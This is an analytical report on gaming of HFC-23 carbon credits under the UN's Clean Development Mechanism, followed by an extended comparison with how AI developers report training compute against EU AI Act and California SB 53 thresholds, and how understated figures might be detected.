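Atmospheric measurements showed a much larger discrepancy after the credits ended. CDM destruction of HFC-23 fell to zero by the end of 2014. China then reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017, and in October 2016 India ordered its producers to burn the gas. If these reports were right, global emissions in 2017 should have been about 2,400 tonnes, but Stanley and colleagues found 12,500 tonnes more. Emissions in 2018 were the highest on record.

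Stanley and colleagues thought China had probably not achieved its reported cuts, but they could not rule out that factories were making unreported HCFC-22 and venting the HFC-23. At a 3% waste ratio, the missing 12,500 tonnes of HFC-23 would require about 417,000 tonnes of unreported HCFC-22, equal to 44% of the world's reported output in 2017. That much would be hard to conceal, though a smaller amount of hidden production could explain part of the discrepancy. Over 2015 to 2017 the discrepancy totaled 24,400 tonnes of HFC-23, with the same warming effect as about 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

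In 2014 the mismatch was in the opposite direction. CDM destruction had ended, and reported HCFC-22 output implied emissions of about 20,800 tonnes, but air measurements showed only 14,500. Stanley and colleagues suggest that some plants kept running their furnaces without credits. A lower waste ratio could also account for part of the difference, if other plants reduced theirs after credits stopped, as Changshu Haike had. It could account for all of the difference only if the average ratio in developing countries was about 0.9 percentage points lower than the estimate assumed. The air measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

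These figures stop at 2018, before the strictest rules took effect. Since 1 January 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required producers to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production "to the extent practicable", according to the industry briefing *Trends in HFC-23 By-product Emissions from HCFC-22 Production*.

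## What the UN inquiry concluded and how many credits were excess

Complaints about the AM0001 rulebook began years before CDM Watch sent in its data. Schneider, Graichen and Stricker of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, wrote in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects* (2004) that they were "highly concerned" about the rulebook's effects on the climate and the ozone layer. In December 2007 a Swiss campaign group, Noe21, asked the Board to revise the rulebook. The Board had still not considered that request by May 2009, according to CDM Watch's *Trouble with HFC-23 Projects* (2009).

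The request made in March or April 2010 was harder to ignore because it used the plants' own reports. According to ThinkToSustain, Lambert Schneider, first author of the 2004 submission, evaluated the data for it. He later wrote the 2011 journal article on the same plants.

### Credits on hold

In July 2010 the CDM Meth Panel told the Board that it should investigate the limit on the waste ratio, the limit on output, and the lifetime of the plants. New plants could not earn credits, so an owner who replaced an old plant with a cleaner one would lose the income from credits. The panel saw a strong incentive to keep old plants running past their normal lifetime.

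The Board asked the panel to study the HCFC-22 market, how far operators could influence the waste ratio, recent technical improvements, and plant lifetimes. On 18 August the Board delayed a claim for 3,260,020 credits from project 306 (Changshu 3F Zhonghao), and by 25 August it was reviewing six projects and more than 9 million credits, according to EIA. In September, UNFCCC (2010) announced that every claim from the 19 projects would go to review until the Board's November meeting.

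### The World Bank's defence

Five days after the Board ordered the study, the World Bank published a defence of the projects on its website. One of its funds had agreed to pay €775 million for 129.3 million credits from projects 11 and 306, both of which CDM Watch suspected of gaming. The credits were worth about €1.76 billion at market prices in August 2010, so the fund had nearly €1 billion in unrealised gains at stake. EIA, which had no money in the credits but was campaigning against them, complained that the defence did not mention the contract. The Bank did list the contract elsewhere on its site.

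The Bank called CDM Watch's analysis "narrow and simplistic", as Eco-Business reported, and said it ignored the plants' operating conditions and capacity. The Bank also made two claims that outsiders could check.

The Bank said that income from credits did not exceed income from HCFC-22. EIA replied with prices from China, where HCFC-22 had reached a record €1,626 a tonne. At project 306's cut-off of 2.88%, each tonne of HCFC-22 earns 337 credits, worth €2,022 at the €6 each that the Bank's fund had agreed to pay. The Chinese tax reduces that to €708, so the Bank was right about the money a Chinese plant kept. But the raw materials for a tonne of HCFC-22 cost about €1,026, which left about €600 from the refrigerant. Burning the waste gas cost about €57, which left about €651 from the credits. Even after tax, the plant made slightly more from the credits than from the refrigerant.

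The Bank's claim does not hold for India, which had no such tax. According to company reports cited by EIA, the Indian producer SRF earned 63% of its fluorochemical revenue from credits in 2008 and 66% in 2009.

The Bank also claimed that plants outside the CDM had higher waste ratios, averaging 3.7%. That figure was the disputed estimate that Stephen Montzka and colleagues made from air measurements, and Montzka told EIA that his team had not tried to verify the ratios at actual plants.

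The Bank also advised the Board not to suspend AM0001, because credits were the only money available for burning HFC-23 in developing countries. Global HFC-23 emissions rose to a record after the credits ended, which supports this argument.

### The verdict

The panel reported to the Board in November 2010. According to the CDM Executive Board summary, the panel found CDM Watch's allegations "correct for the specific instance" but not true of all the plants, and it declined to judge the operators' conduct. It also did not address whether the CDM was the cheapest way to cut these emissions.

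It did answer a narrower question, which was whether AM0001 accurately described what would have happened without the CDM. It found several circumstances in which the rulebook might credit too much:

- An operator could have lowered the waste ratio but had no reason to go below the cut-off.
- A plant might have made less HCFC-22 without the credits.
- A plant might have closed or installed better equipment.

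The panel could not tell at which plants these things had happened, and it did not estimate the excess. On the other side, it noted that some plants burned HFC-23 that earned them no credits. It doubted that plants were making HCFC-22 mainly for the waste gas, because the rules capped creditable output and demand for HCFC-22 was much higher than the caps. It still recommended revising the rules.

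Campaigners later described the findings more strongly than the panel had. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) refers to "widespread fraud" by Chinese and Indian manufacturers. The panel found no fraud, but it had not looked for any. Its members also had a stake in the outcome, because the panel had drafted the limits it was reviewing.

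### New rules for later periods

The Board considered the report at its meeting in Cancún on 22–26 November 2010 (CDM Executive Board, *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Fifty-Eighth Meeting Report*, 2010). It put AM0001 on hold and ordered a revision (UNFCCC, *CDM EB 58 Press Highlights*, 2010). At the same meeting it approved 17 of the claims it had been holding, from 12 projects (Carr, *Un Emissions Board Hands Out Credits for 12 HFC-23 Projects*, 2010). These came to almost 20 million credits, and CDM Watch's *UN Issues Millions of Carbon Credits* (2010) calls the two decisions together incoherent.

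The hold had little practical effect, because most or all eligible plants had already registered. It mattered mainly for renewals, such as the one the plant in Ulsan, South Korea, had requested.

The panel's May 2011 draft gave the Board a choice between creditable ratios of 1% and 1.4%. It also based the production cap on a plant's average past output instead of its highest. CDM Watch asked for 0.2% in its *Note on the Proposed Methodology Revision for AM0001* (2011). At $10 a credit, a 1% ratio would still pay a plant $1,170 for each tonne of HCFC-22, about the low end of the refrigerant's price. A 0.2% ratio would pay $234, so a manager would be much less likely to make a tonne that nobody needs.

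The Board postponed its decision in mid-2011, according to CDM Watch's *HFC-23 update* (2011). It then asked the panel about a compromise. Plants would normally earn credits at 1%, but at 1.2% if they also burned waste gas from newer production lines that could not earn credits. The extra gas burned would have to at least match the extra credits.

The panel saw that this could be gamed too. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* has an example of a plant that makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on its creditable lines and 2,000 tonnes on a newer one. The higher ratio would earn it 702,000 more credits. If the small line had a waste ratio of 2%, burning its gas would avoid only 468,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the plant would not qualify. By raising that line's ratio to 3%, the operator could qualify. (The panel gives 2.5%, but that comes to only 585,000 tonnes.)

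The panel's solution, set out in the CDM Executive Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, was to require the newer lines to make at least 20% of the plant's HCFC-22. At that share, a line with a ratio of 0.8% produces enough gas to qualify, so the operator gains nothing by raising the ratio. To account for vented gas, the draft subtracted the HFC-23 that the furnace destroyed from the amount that the creditable lines formed, and counted the difference as the plant's own emissions.

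In November 2011 the Board adopted a revision that cut the credits a plant could earn by two-thirds, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. The new rules applied only when a project began a new crediting period. At the same meeting the Board renewed the Ulsan project under the old rules, effective 1 January 2010, which entitled the project to as many as 4.3 million credits by the end of November 2011.

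CDM Watch had also tried to change the current crediting periods. In December 2010 it asked the Board for a "clarification", a type of ruling that takes effect immediately (Carr, 2010, *CDM Watch Turns Focus to Curb HFC-Credit Supply Before 2013*). The ruling eventually came into force. According to CDM Watch's *Small decision, big impact*, the Board then reviewed claims for 6.2 million credits from seven projects, and another project withdrew a claim for 2.8 million.

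### The bans

The buyers did more to limit the credits. The European Commission proposed a ban in the week of the Cancún meeting. Companies in the EU's carbon market could not use HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand banned them from December 2012, according to Munnings and colleagues.

The EU ban covered companies but not governments, which could also use credits toward their national targets for 2013 to 2020. In June 2011, 15 countries joined Denmark in a voluntary promise not to use HFC-23 credits this way. Four more were about to join, and CDM Watch named the seven others that had not, including Italy, Spain and Poland.

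The bans stopped European companies from using the credits before any of the 12 projects in China and Mexico that Munnings and colleagues list had to renew under the new 1% ratio. The first of their crediting periods ended in June 2013. HFC-23 projects had received about 218 million credits by August 2010 and 540 million by July 2015, so about three-fifths of the total came after CDM Watch's request.

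### Why the Board kept issuing credits

Calel offers a game theory explanation for why the Board could not refuse to issue credits. In his model, a developer decides whether to make a product that creates a greenhouse gas, and the Board then decides whether to issue credits for destroying the gas. The Board knows the developer would not make the product without the credits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the product alone earns the developer $2 million, another use of the money would earn $5 million, and credits would add $30 million after the cost of a furnace. The developer produces only if it expects credits. If it doesn't produce, it emits nothing. If it produces and receives credits, it burns the gas and emits 1 tonne. If it produces and the Board withholds the credits, it vents the gas and emits 100 tonnes.

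The Board would like the developer not to produce, and it can threaten to withhold credits from anyone who does. But once production has started, withholding them leads to 100 tonnes of emissions instead of 1. The developer can predict that the Board will give in, so it produces. Calel argues that repeating the game doesn't help, because a developer who always produces gets the best possible result every time. He concludes that the CDM needs a way to make refusals credible or, failing that, a multilateral fund should pay for HFC-23 destruction directly.

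The real Board behaved much like the one in the model when it released the held credits and renewed Ulsan under the old rules. China's response to the European ban also fits the model. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, China threatened to vent all its HFC-23 unless the EU reversed the ban.

However, the model counts the emissions at the plant but leaves out those of the credit's buyer. Every credit lets its buyer emit a tonne more, so issuing 99 credits for gas that would not otherwise have existed leads to 100 tonnes of emissions in total, the same as withholding them. A Board that counted both would gain nothing for the climate by issuing the credits, so the argument works only if the Board cares mainly about emissions at the plant.

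In the model, the Board can also only issue all the credits or none. Burning HFC-23 costs less than $0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a plant with a 3% waste ratio would spend about $35 to burn the gas from each tonne of HCFC-22. Even with a creditable ratio of 0.2%, it would earn $234 per tonne of HCFC-22 at $10 a credit. The Board could therefore have removed more than 90% of the credits without giving the plant a reason to vent. Four months after Calel's paper, it removed two-thirds for future periods.

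### Displaced production

The number of excess credits depends partly on what happened at other factories. If a CDM plant made more HCFC-22 because of the credits, some of the extra output probably replaced refrigerant that another plant would have made, along with that plant's HFC-23. The results in the table are calculated by assuming that a plant made 1,000 additional tonnes of HCFC-22 at a 3% HFC-23 ratio, burned the HFC-23 and earned 351,000 credits.

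| What the extra 1,000 tonnes replaced | HFC-23 avoided elsewhere | Credits too many (+) or too few (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a new plant that vents at a 2% ratio | 20 tonnes | +117,000 |
| Output of a plant that vents at 2.86%, the lower estimate from air measurements | 28.6 tonnes | +16,000 |
| Output of a plant that vents at 3.7%, the World Bank's figure | 37 tonnes | −82,000 |
| Output of a plant in a country with an emission target | none that counts | +351,000 |
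| Nothing, because cheaper HCFC-22 created new demand | none | +351,000 |

In the fourth row, the other plant may well emit less, but its country can then emit more elsewhere and still meet its target. This is why the dispute over the 3.7% figure mattered. If the Bank was right, moving production to CDM plants avoided more emissions than the credits represented.

HCFC-22 output in rich countries fell from 361,000 tonnes in 2000 to 292,000 in 2008. Carbon Market Watch thought production might have moved out of these countries, but a fall was expected anyway because the Montreal Protocol was already making them phase out the refrigerant. The CDM Executive Board summary describes this kind of displacement as less likely, because most of the trade in HCFC-22 was between developing countries.

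### Three scenarios and three cases

Munnings and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of the net effect, covering 12 projects from 2006 to 2013. They estimated how much HFC-23 each plant would have vented without the CDM and compared this with the most it could earn credits for. If a plant would have vented 300 tonnes and could earn credits for 350, the scheme over-credited it by 50 tonnes. If it could earn credits for only 250, it was under-credited by 50 tonnes, because it burned that amount without earning credits for it.

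The venting estimate starts with each plant's HFC-23 in 2002, before the scheme's rules were public, and applies one of three growth scenarios. In the low scenario, emissions rise until 2006 and then fall as plants install furnaces without the CDM. In the intermediate scenario, they grow by 4.6% a year until 2007 and then stay level. In the high scenario, they keep growing and nearly triple by 2013.

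The three incentive cases differ in how much gaming they include. The benchmark case replaces the plants' recorded base years with forecast growth from 2002, which nobody could have inflated. The "perverse incentives" case uses the recorded base years, and Munnings and colleagues think it best describes the real CDM. The "strong" case also assumes that without the CDM, projects 767 and 151 would have made no HCFC-22 and so vented no HFC-23. The table gives over-credited and under-credited HFC-23, in tonnes.

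| Case | Low scenario | Intermediate scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 7,411 over, 2,928 under | 0 over, 5,129 under | 0 over, 37,495 under |
| Perverse incentives | 11,484 over, 3,507 under | 5,926 over, 5,941 under | 187 over, 34,187 under |
| Strong perverse incentives | 13,596 over, 3,650 under | 8,392 over, 5,656 under | 2,877 over, 31,899 under |

In the intermediate scenario with perverse incentives, the two amounts almost cancel out. The over-credited 5,926 tonnes equal about 69 million credits, or 14% of the 486 million the plants could have earned. Munnings and colleagues conclude that the projects probably had little net effect on emissions, and that banning the credits on the grounds that plants received far too many was "likely unfounded".

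The full range of estimates runs from an excess of credits for 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a shortfall of 555 million tonnes, using the newer warming value of 14,800 for HFC-23. With the value of 11,700 that the credit rules used, the range is from an excess of 116 million tonnes to a shortfall of 439 million.

### Testing the estimate

Neither end of that range is likely. The low scenario assumes plants would install furnaces on their own, which no plant in a developing country is known to have done. The high scenario applies a growth forecast for all developing countries to individual old plants, but much of the forecast growth came from new factories, which the forecast assumed would have a 4% waste ratio. HFC-23 output at the 12 plants grew by 29% between 2002 and 2004, and TEAP's estimates put the CDM plants' capacity 30 to 38% above their caps. Unless they expanded,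 the 12 plants would have made perhaps 1.7 or 1.8 times as much HFC-23 as in 2002, even at full capacity.

The near-zero result in the middle depends on a few plants. Project 193 accounts for 3,483 of the 5,941 under-credited tonnes, or 59%. The projection in effect keeps its waste ratio at the 2002 level of 5.80%, but the ratio had fallen to 4.06% by 2004 and was close to 3% once the plant was earning credits. HFC-23 above the cut-off earned no credits, so the plant's main reason to reduce it was to save raw material, and it would have had that reason without the CDM too. Starting the projection at 4.06% changes the overall result to about 2,200 over-credited tonnes, or 26 million credits. Starting at 3% gives about 41 million credits.

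Projects 11 and 306, the two in the World Bank's contract, account for two-thirds of the over-crediting. The credit estimates and waste ratios that Munnings and colleagues list imply that each plant's creditable output was about twice its 2002 output. In this model, how close their waste ratios were to the cut-offs does not affect their over-crediting. If the growth in output was genuine and would have lasted, the two projects were not over-credited, and the overall result becomes about 47 million credits too few. If the owners inflated output, or if the growth came from converting old CFC output into HCFC-22, the over-crediting remains. HFC-23 at the 12 plants together did not grow faster than forecast in the base years, which is some evidence against widespread inflation.

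The waste ratio matters even more. Schneider argued that without the credits, plants would have moved to lower ratios over time. The forecast behind the low and high scenarios uses a 2% ratio for existing plants, which Munnings and colleagues call reasonable, if slightly optimistic. But they applied only its growth rates to the plants' 2002 waste, when the average ratio was 3.2%. EIA gives the average cut-off as 2.75%, so if plants would have produced up to their caps at a 2% ratio, 27% of the credits were excess, or about 130 million.

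EIA estimated that half to two-thirds of the credits were excess, a higher figure because it assumed that plants would have matched the best-practice ratio of 1 to 1.4%. Changshu Haike did reach 1.1% when it could not earn credits, but the average plant's ratio was above 3% before the scheme, even though saving raw material was already worthwhile. EIA's figure is better read as the share of HFC-23 that plants could have avoided making than as the share they would have avoided without the credits.

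The model may also understate the benefits. Munnings and colleagues cite a study which found that plants destroyed 20% more HFC-23 than they received credits for, but did not use this figure because the CDM may have influenced how much HFC-23 the plants made. Their method also counts all the extra HFC-23 a plant made because of the credits as excess, even if the plant displaced production at another plant that would have vented its HFC-23.

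### Gaming at an under-credited plant

Gaming and under-crediting can happen at the same plant in the same year, as they did at Changshu Haike, which kept producing after it had used up its cap. If it ran steadily, it made about 31,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 that year.

In the first seven months, the plant earned credits for 297 tonnes of HFC-23, 98 tonnes more than it would have formed at its later ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22, 1.1%. In the next five months, it made about 12,900 tonnes of HCFC-22 and burned about 142 tonnes of HFC-23 without earning credits.

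If the plant would have made the same amount of refrigerant without the CDM, at a 1.1% ratio, and vented the waste, the scheme prevented 341 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions and issued credits for 297. In that case the plant received too few credits even though it gamed its ratio. If it would have made only its cap of 18,106.5 tonnes of refrigerant, the scheme prevented 199 tonnes of emissions and issued 1.1 million credits too many. The monitoring reports are the same in both cases, so they cannot show how much refrigerant the plant would have made without the credits.

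## What AI developers report about training compute and why they might misstate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chatbot's model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compare its predictions with the real text, and adjust the parameters to reduce the errors. The largest models need more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

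The total depends on a formula and on rules about what to count.

### Two ways to calculate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two formulas. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the length of training in seconds, and H is one chip's theoretical peak in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak that the run achieves.

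Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which the guidelines rate at 989 trillion operations a second each. At 50% utilisation, the run uses about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can get the number of chips and the length of the run from its job records, but utilisation changes constantly as chips wait for data or for each other. At 35%, the same run uses 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵. The run crosses that threshold at 39% utilisation.

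The other method counts the operations in the model's own arithmetic. For many language models, this is approximately:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations (FLOP), where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

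This shortcut works for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer designs use only some of their parameters on each token, so a developer that multiplied by all the parameters would overstate the total compute. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, lists complex designs like these among the difficulties in estimating compute.

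Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers often have to make the estimate before training ends. A reported 9.9 × 10²⁴ could therefore stand for a true total of nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵. The margin does not raise the legal threshold, so a developer that knows its total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ is over the limit. But a developer whose two methods give 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ has an incentive to choose the lower one, much as a plant could choose the most favourable of several gas readings. The possible gain is larger than the 1% to 3% at Quimobásicos.

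### What belongs in the total

Developers usually start by pre-training a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Some also use a model to write new training text, called synthetic data. To decide whether a model is over 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer should generally count all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, though the guidelines list some exceptions.

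| Counts toward the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any model whose parameters the developer merged into the new one or used as its starting point | Training a larger "parent" model that the new model learned to imitate |
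| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Tests of the finished model, exploratory research and failed experiments |

The exception for parent models is probably the most useful to a developer near the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. If training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the large model and 6 × 10²⁴ for the small one, the developer can correctly report 6 × 10²⁴ for the small one. If the large model also wrote private training text for the small one, the developer has to count the compute used to write that text, but still not the compute used to train the large model.

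Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to use distillation, since small models are cheaper to run, so its use alone is not evidence of their motives. But because of the exception, the figure can be well below the compute that made the model capable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a different threshold and a shorter list of what counts toward it. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Orrick's list does not include synthetic data, so a developer may honestly report two different totals for the same model.

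### Who reports what to whom

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, as the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out. The notification includes the training compute to two significant figures and how the developer estimated it.

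The Commission expects developers to estimate their total training compute before pre-training starts, because they reserve chips well in advance. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold need not notify the Commission but should keep monitoring its compute. The Commission normally receives no figure from a developer that claims to be below the threshold, whereas every HFC-23 plant had to file its figures to claim credits.

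Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rough guide, if it took more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Annex XI of the Act covers the documentation for authorities and Annex XII the documentation for companies that build products on the model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice can use a standard form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which gives different readers different amounts of detail:

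| Item | The Commission's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Training time | days, and chip-days for each type of chip | a range, such as 1–3 months | nothing |
| Energy used | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |
| Amount of training data | two significant figures | one significant figure | nothing |
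| Number of parameters | two significant figures | a range | a range |

The AI Office's column contains most of the inputs to both formulas, so its staff could compare the reported compute with chip time and electricity. But authorities see the form only if the AI Office requests it, and they must keep it confidential. Under certain conditions, developers of free, open-source models do not have to provide this documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

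The form also has a space for the developer to explain how it measured compute. Article 53 allows the Commission to set common methods to achieve "comparable and verifiable documentation". Unless it does, two developers with identical training runs could report different totals and both comply with the rules.

The public receives much less. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection, but the list need not include compute figures. In California, any developer that releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must post a transparency report. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists the report's contents as contact details, release date, languages, outputs, intended uses and limits on use. Training compute is not among them, so a reader learns at most that the model is over the threshold.

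According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing AI risks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, but must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. New York's law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

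### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model recalled from the market. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that it did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

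The European Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or negligently, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 101*. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. The HFC-23 dispute stalled over what the plants' managers had intended, but the Commission would only need to show that a developer who reported a false compute figure had been negligent.

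Discovering a false figure is harder. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Companies that build on a model can file complaints against its developer, but the standard form gives them no figures for compute, energy or training data, so they are unlikely to notice a wrong total. In its collection of studies, the Commission's research centre also discusses the problem of verifying declared and undeclared training runs.

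The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the detailed training data summaries the Act requires. Mondaq does not mention training compute in either group. The missing summaries are a sensible place to start because anyone can see that a public document is missing, while outsiders cannot see an understated compute figure in a confidential file.

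### What outsiders can work out

Some developers publish enough for others to estimate their compute. In an annex to its guidelines, the Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed small models. For two of them it used chip-hours from the "model card", a short public description that developers often release with a model. One card listed 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the real utilisation was between 30% and 60%, the total was between 4.0 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

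For the other six, the Commission multiplied parameters by tokens. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. The largest of the eight models, with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least compute, 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. One with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on 11 times as many tokens.

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses both methods to estimate the compute of many models, including the largest. When a developer publishes neither chip-hours nor token counts, outsiders may have to guess the number of chips from reported purchases, or the length of training from release dates, and the errors multiply. If the guesses for chips, days and utilisation could each be off by a factor of 1.5, the total could be off by a factor of 3.4, so the true figure behind an estimate of 10²⁵ could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.4 × 10²⁵. Such estimates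 are good enough to follow the growth of the industry, but not to show that a particular developer has understated its total by 30%.

### Why a developer might want a different figure

A plant below its limits gained from every extra tonne of HFC-23, but a developer gains only by getting its figure below a compute threshold. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gains nothing under EU law by reporting 6 × 10²⁵, because the same duties apply. A developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ could avoid those duties by lowering its figure by a little over 9%.

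Developers just above a threshold have the strongest incentive to understate their compute, and they are not necessarily the leading developers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would free many of these developers from the duties, but it would give the same incentive to those just above the new threshold.

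Developers of open-source models have slightly more to lose by crossing the threshold, since they lose their exemption from documentation as well.

Two features of the EU law weaken the incentive to understate compute. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its compute is below 10²⁵, so reporting a low figure does not guarantee that a developer avoids the duties. A developer over the threshold can also argue openly that its model is not among the most advanced. This process is slow, the developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Still, it gives a developer whose weak model used a lot of compute a legal alternative to understating the total, whereas AM0001 gave the plants no similar option.

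A developer that is raising money may also want to overstate its compute, because a large training run suggests access to chips, money and skilled engineers. This is an inference from how the business works, not a finding about any company. A company could also give regulators a low total and investors a high one without lying to either. The investors' total might include failed experiments and the training of a parent model, which the Commission's figure leaves out. Few people would see both numbers, because the filings are confidential, unlike the plants' monitoring reports.

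Many developers have a simpler reason to say little about compute. The figures help competitors work out how a model was built, so readers can infer little from a developer's silence.

### Three ways to reach a low figure

Suppose a developer plans a model that will take 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP: 8.0 × 10²⁴ for pre-training, 3.5 × 10²⁴ for generating private synthetic data, and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer wants to stay under the EU threshold and could arrive at a figure of 9.5 × 10²⁴ in three ways.

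| What the developer does | Compute that should count | Figure it gives | Closest HFC-23 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a smaller model | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Holding the waste ratio at the cut-off, or stopping production at the cap |
| Leaves out the synthetic data | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Picking the most favourable gas reading |
| Enters 36.5% utilisation when its logs show 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Recording HCFC-22 that the plant never made |

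A developer can legally train a smaller model to suit the rule and report its compute accurately. This resembles what CDM Watch accused the plants of doing, but a plant that kept its waste ratio high made more of the gas that the scheme was meant to reduce, while a developer that trains a smaller model uses less of the compute that the law treats as a sign of risk. Regulators may welcome that. They have more reason to worry if the developer makes up the difference with compute that doesn't count, for example by distilling the model from a much larger one.

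Leaving out a stage is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether the rules include that stage. In this example they do, so the developer has departed from the Commission's guidelines. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that described its method openly could defend its count as a different reading of the law. It could also publish the synthetic data, in which case the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would no longer count and the correct total would be 9.5 × 10²⁴, even though the developer had run the same computations.

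Entering a false utilisation is a lie. It would be the easiest of the three to prove if an investigator could see the developer's logs, because the dispute would be about a recorded number, not definitions or motives. Without the logs, all three would look the same to an outsider, who would see a model that its developer treats as below the threshold.

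## Looking for clustering around compute thresholds

The Meth Panel counted twelve HFC-23 plants that stopped making refrigerant when they reached their production caps. The closest AI equivalent would be a group of developers who finish training just short of a compute threshold. An analyst would find many models trained with about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and few with 1.05 × 10²⁵, or the same pattern around California's threshold of 10²⁶.

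### Filings that start at the threshold

To see a cluster, an analyst needs figures from both sides of the threshold. Every plant that wanted credits had to file them, but a developer has to notify the European Commission only about models that have reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The resulting data are truncated, so any models that developers deliberately kept under the threshold would be missing.

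Truncated filings could still show a gap. If developers avoided the threshold, few models would have totals slightly above it, and the number of models would rise again at higher totals. But a gap would not show whether developers had instead trained smaller models, misreported large ones or trained nothing.

Other documents do cover models below the threshold:

| Document | Covers models below the threshold? | Who can read the compute figure |
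|---|---|---|
| Notification to the Commission | No | The Commission |
| Public list of models with systemic risk | No, unless the Commission has designated them | Nobody, unless the Commission chooses to include it |
| Technical documentation under the EU AI Act | Yes, from about 10²³ FLOP, except for some open-source models | The AI Office, to two significant figures; national authorities, as an order of magnitude |
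| California transparency report | No | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to include it |
| Model cards and research papers | Some | Anyone |
| Epoch AI's database | Many | Anyone, but many figures are estimates |

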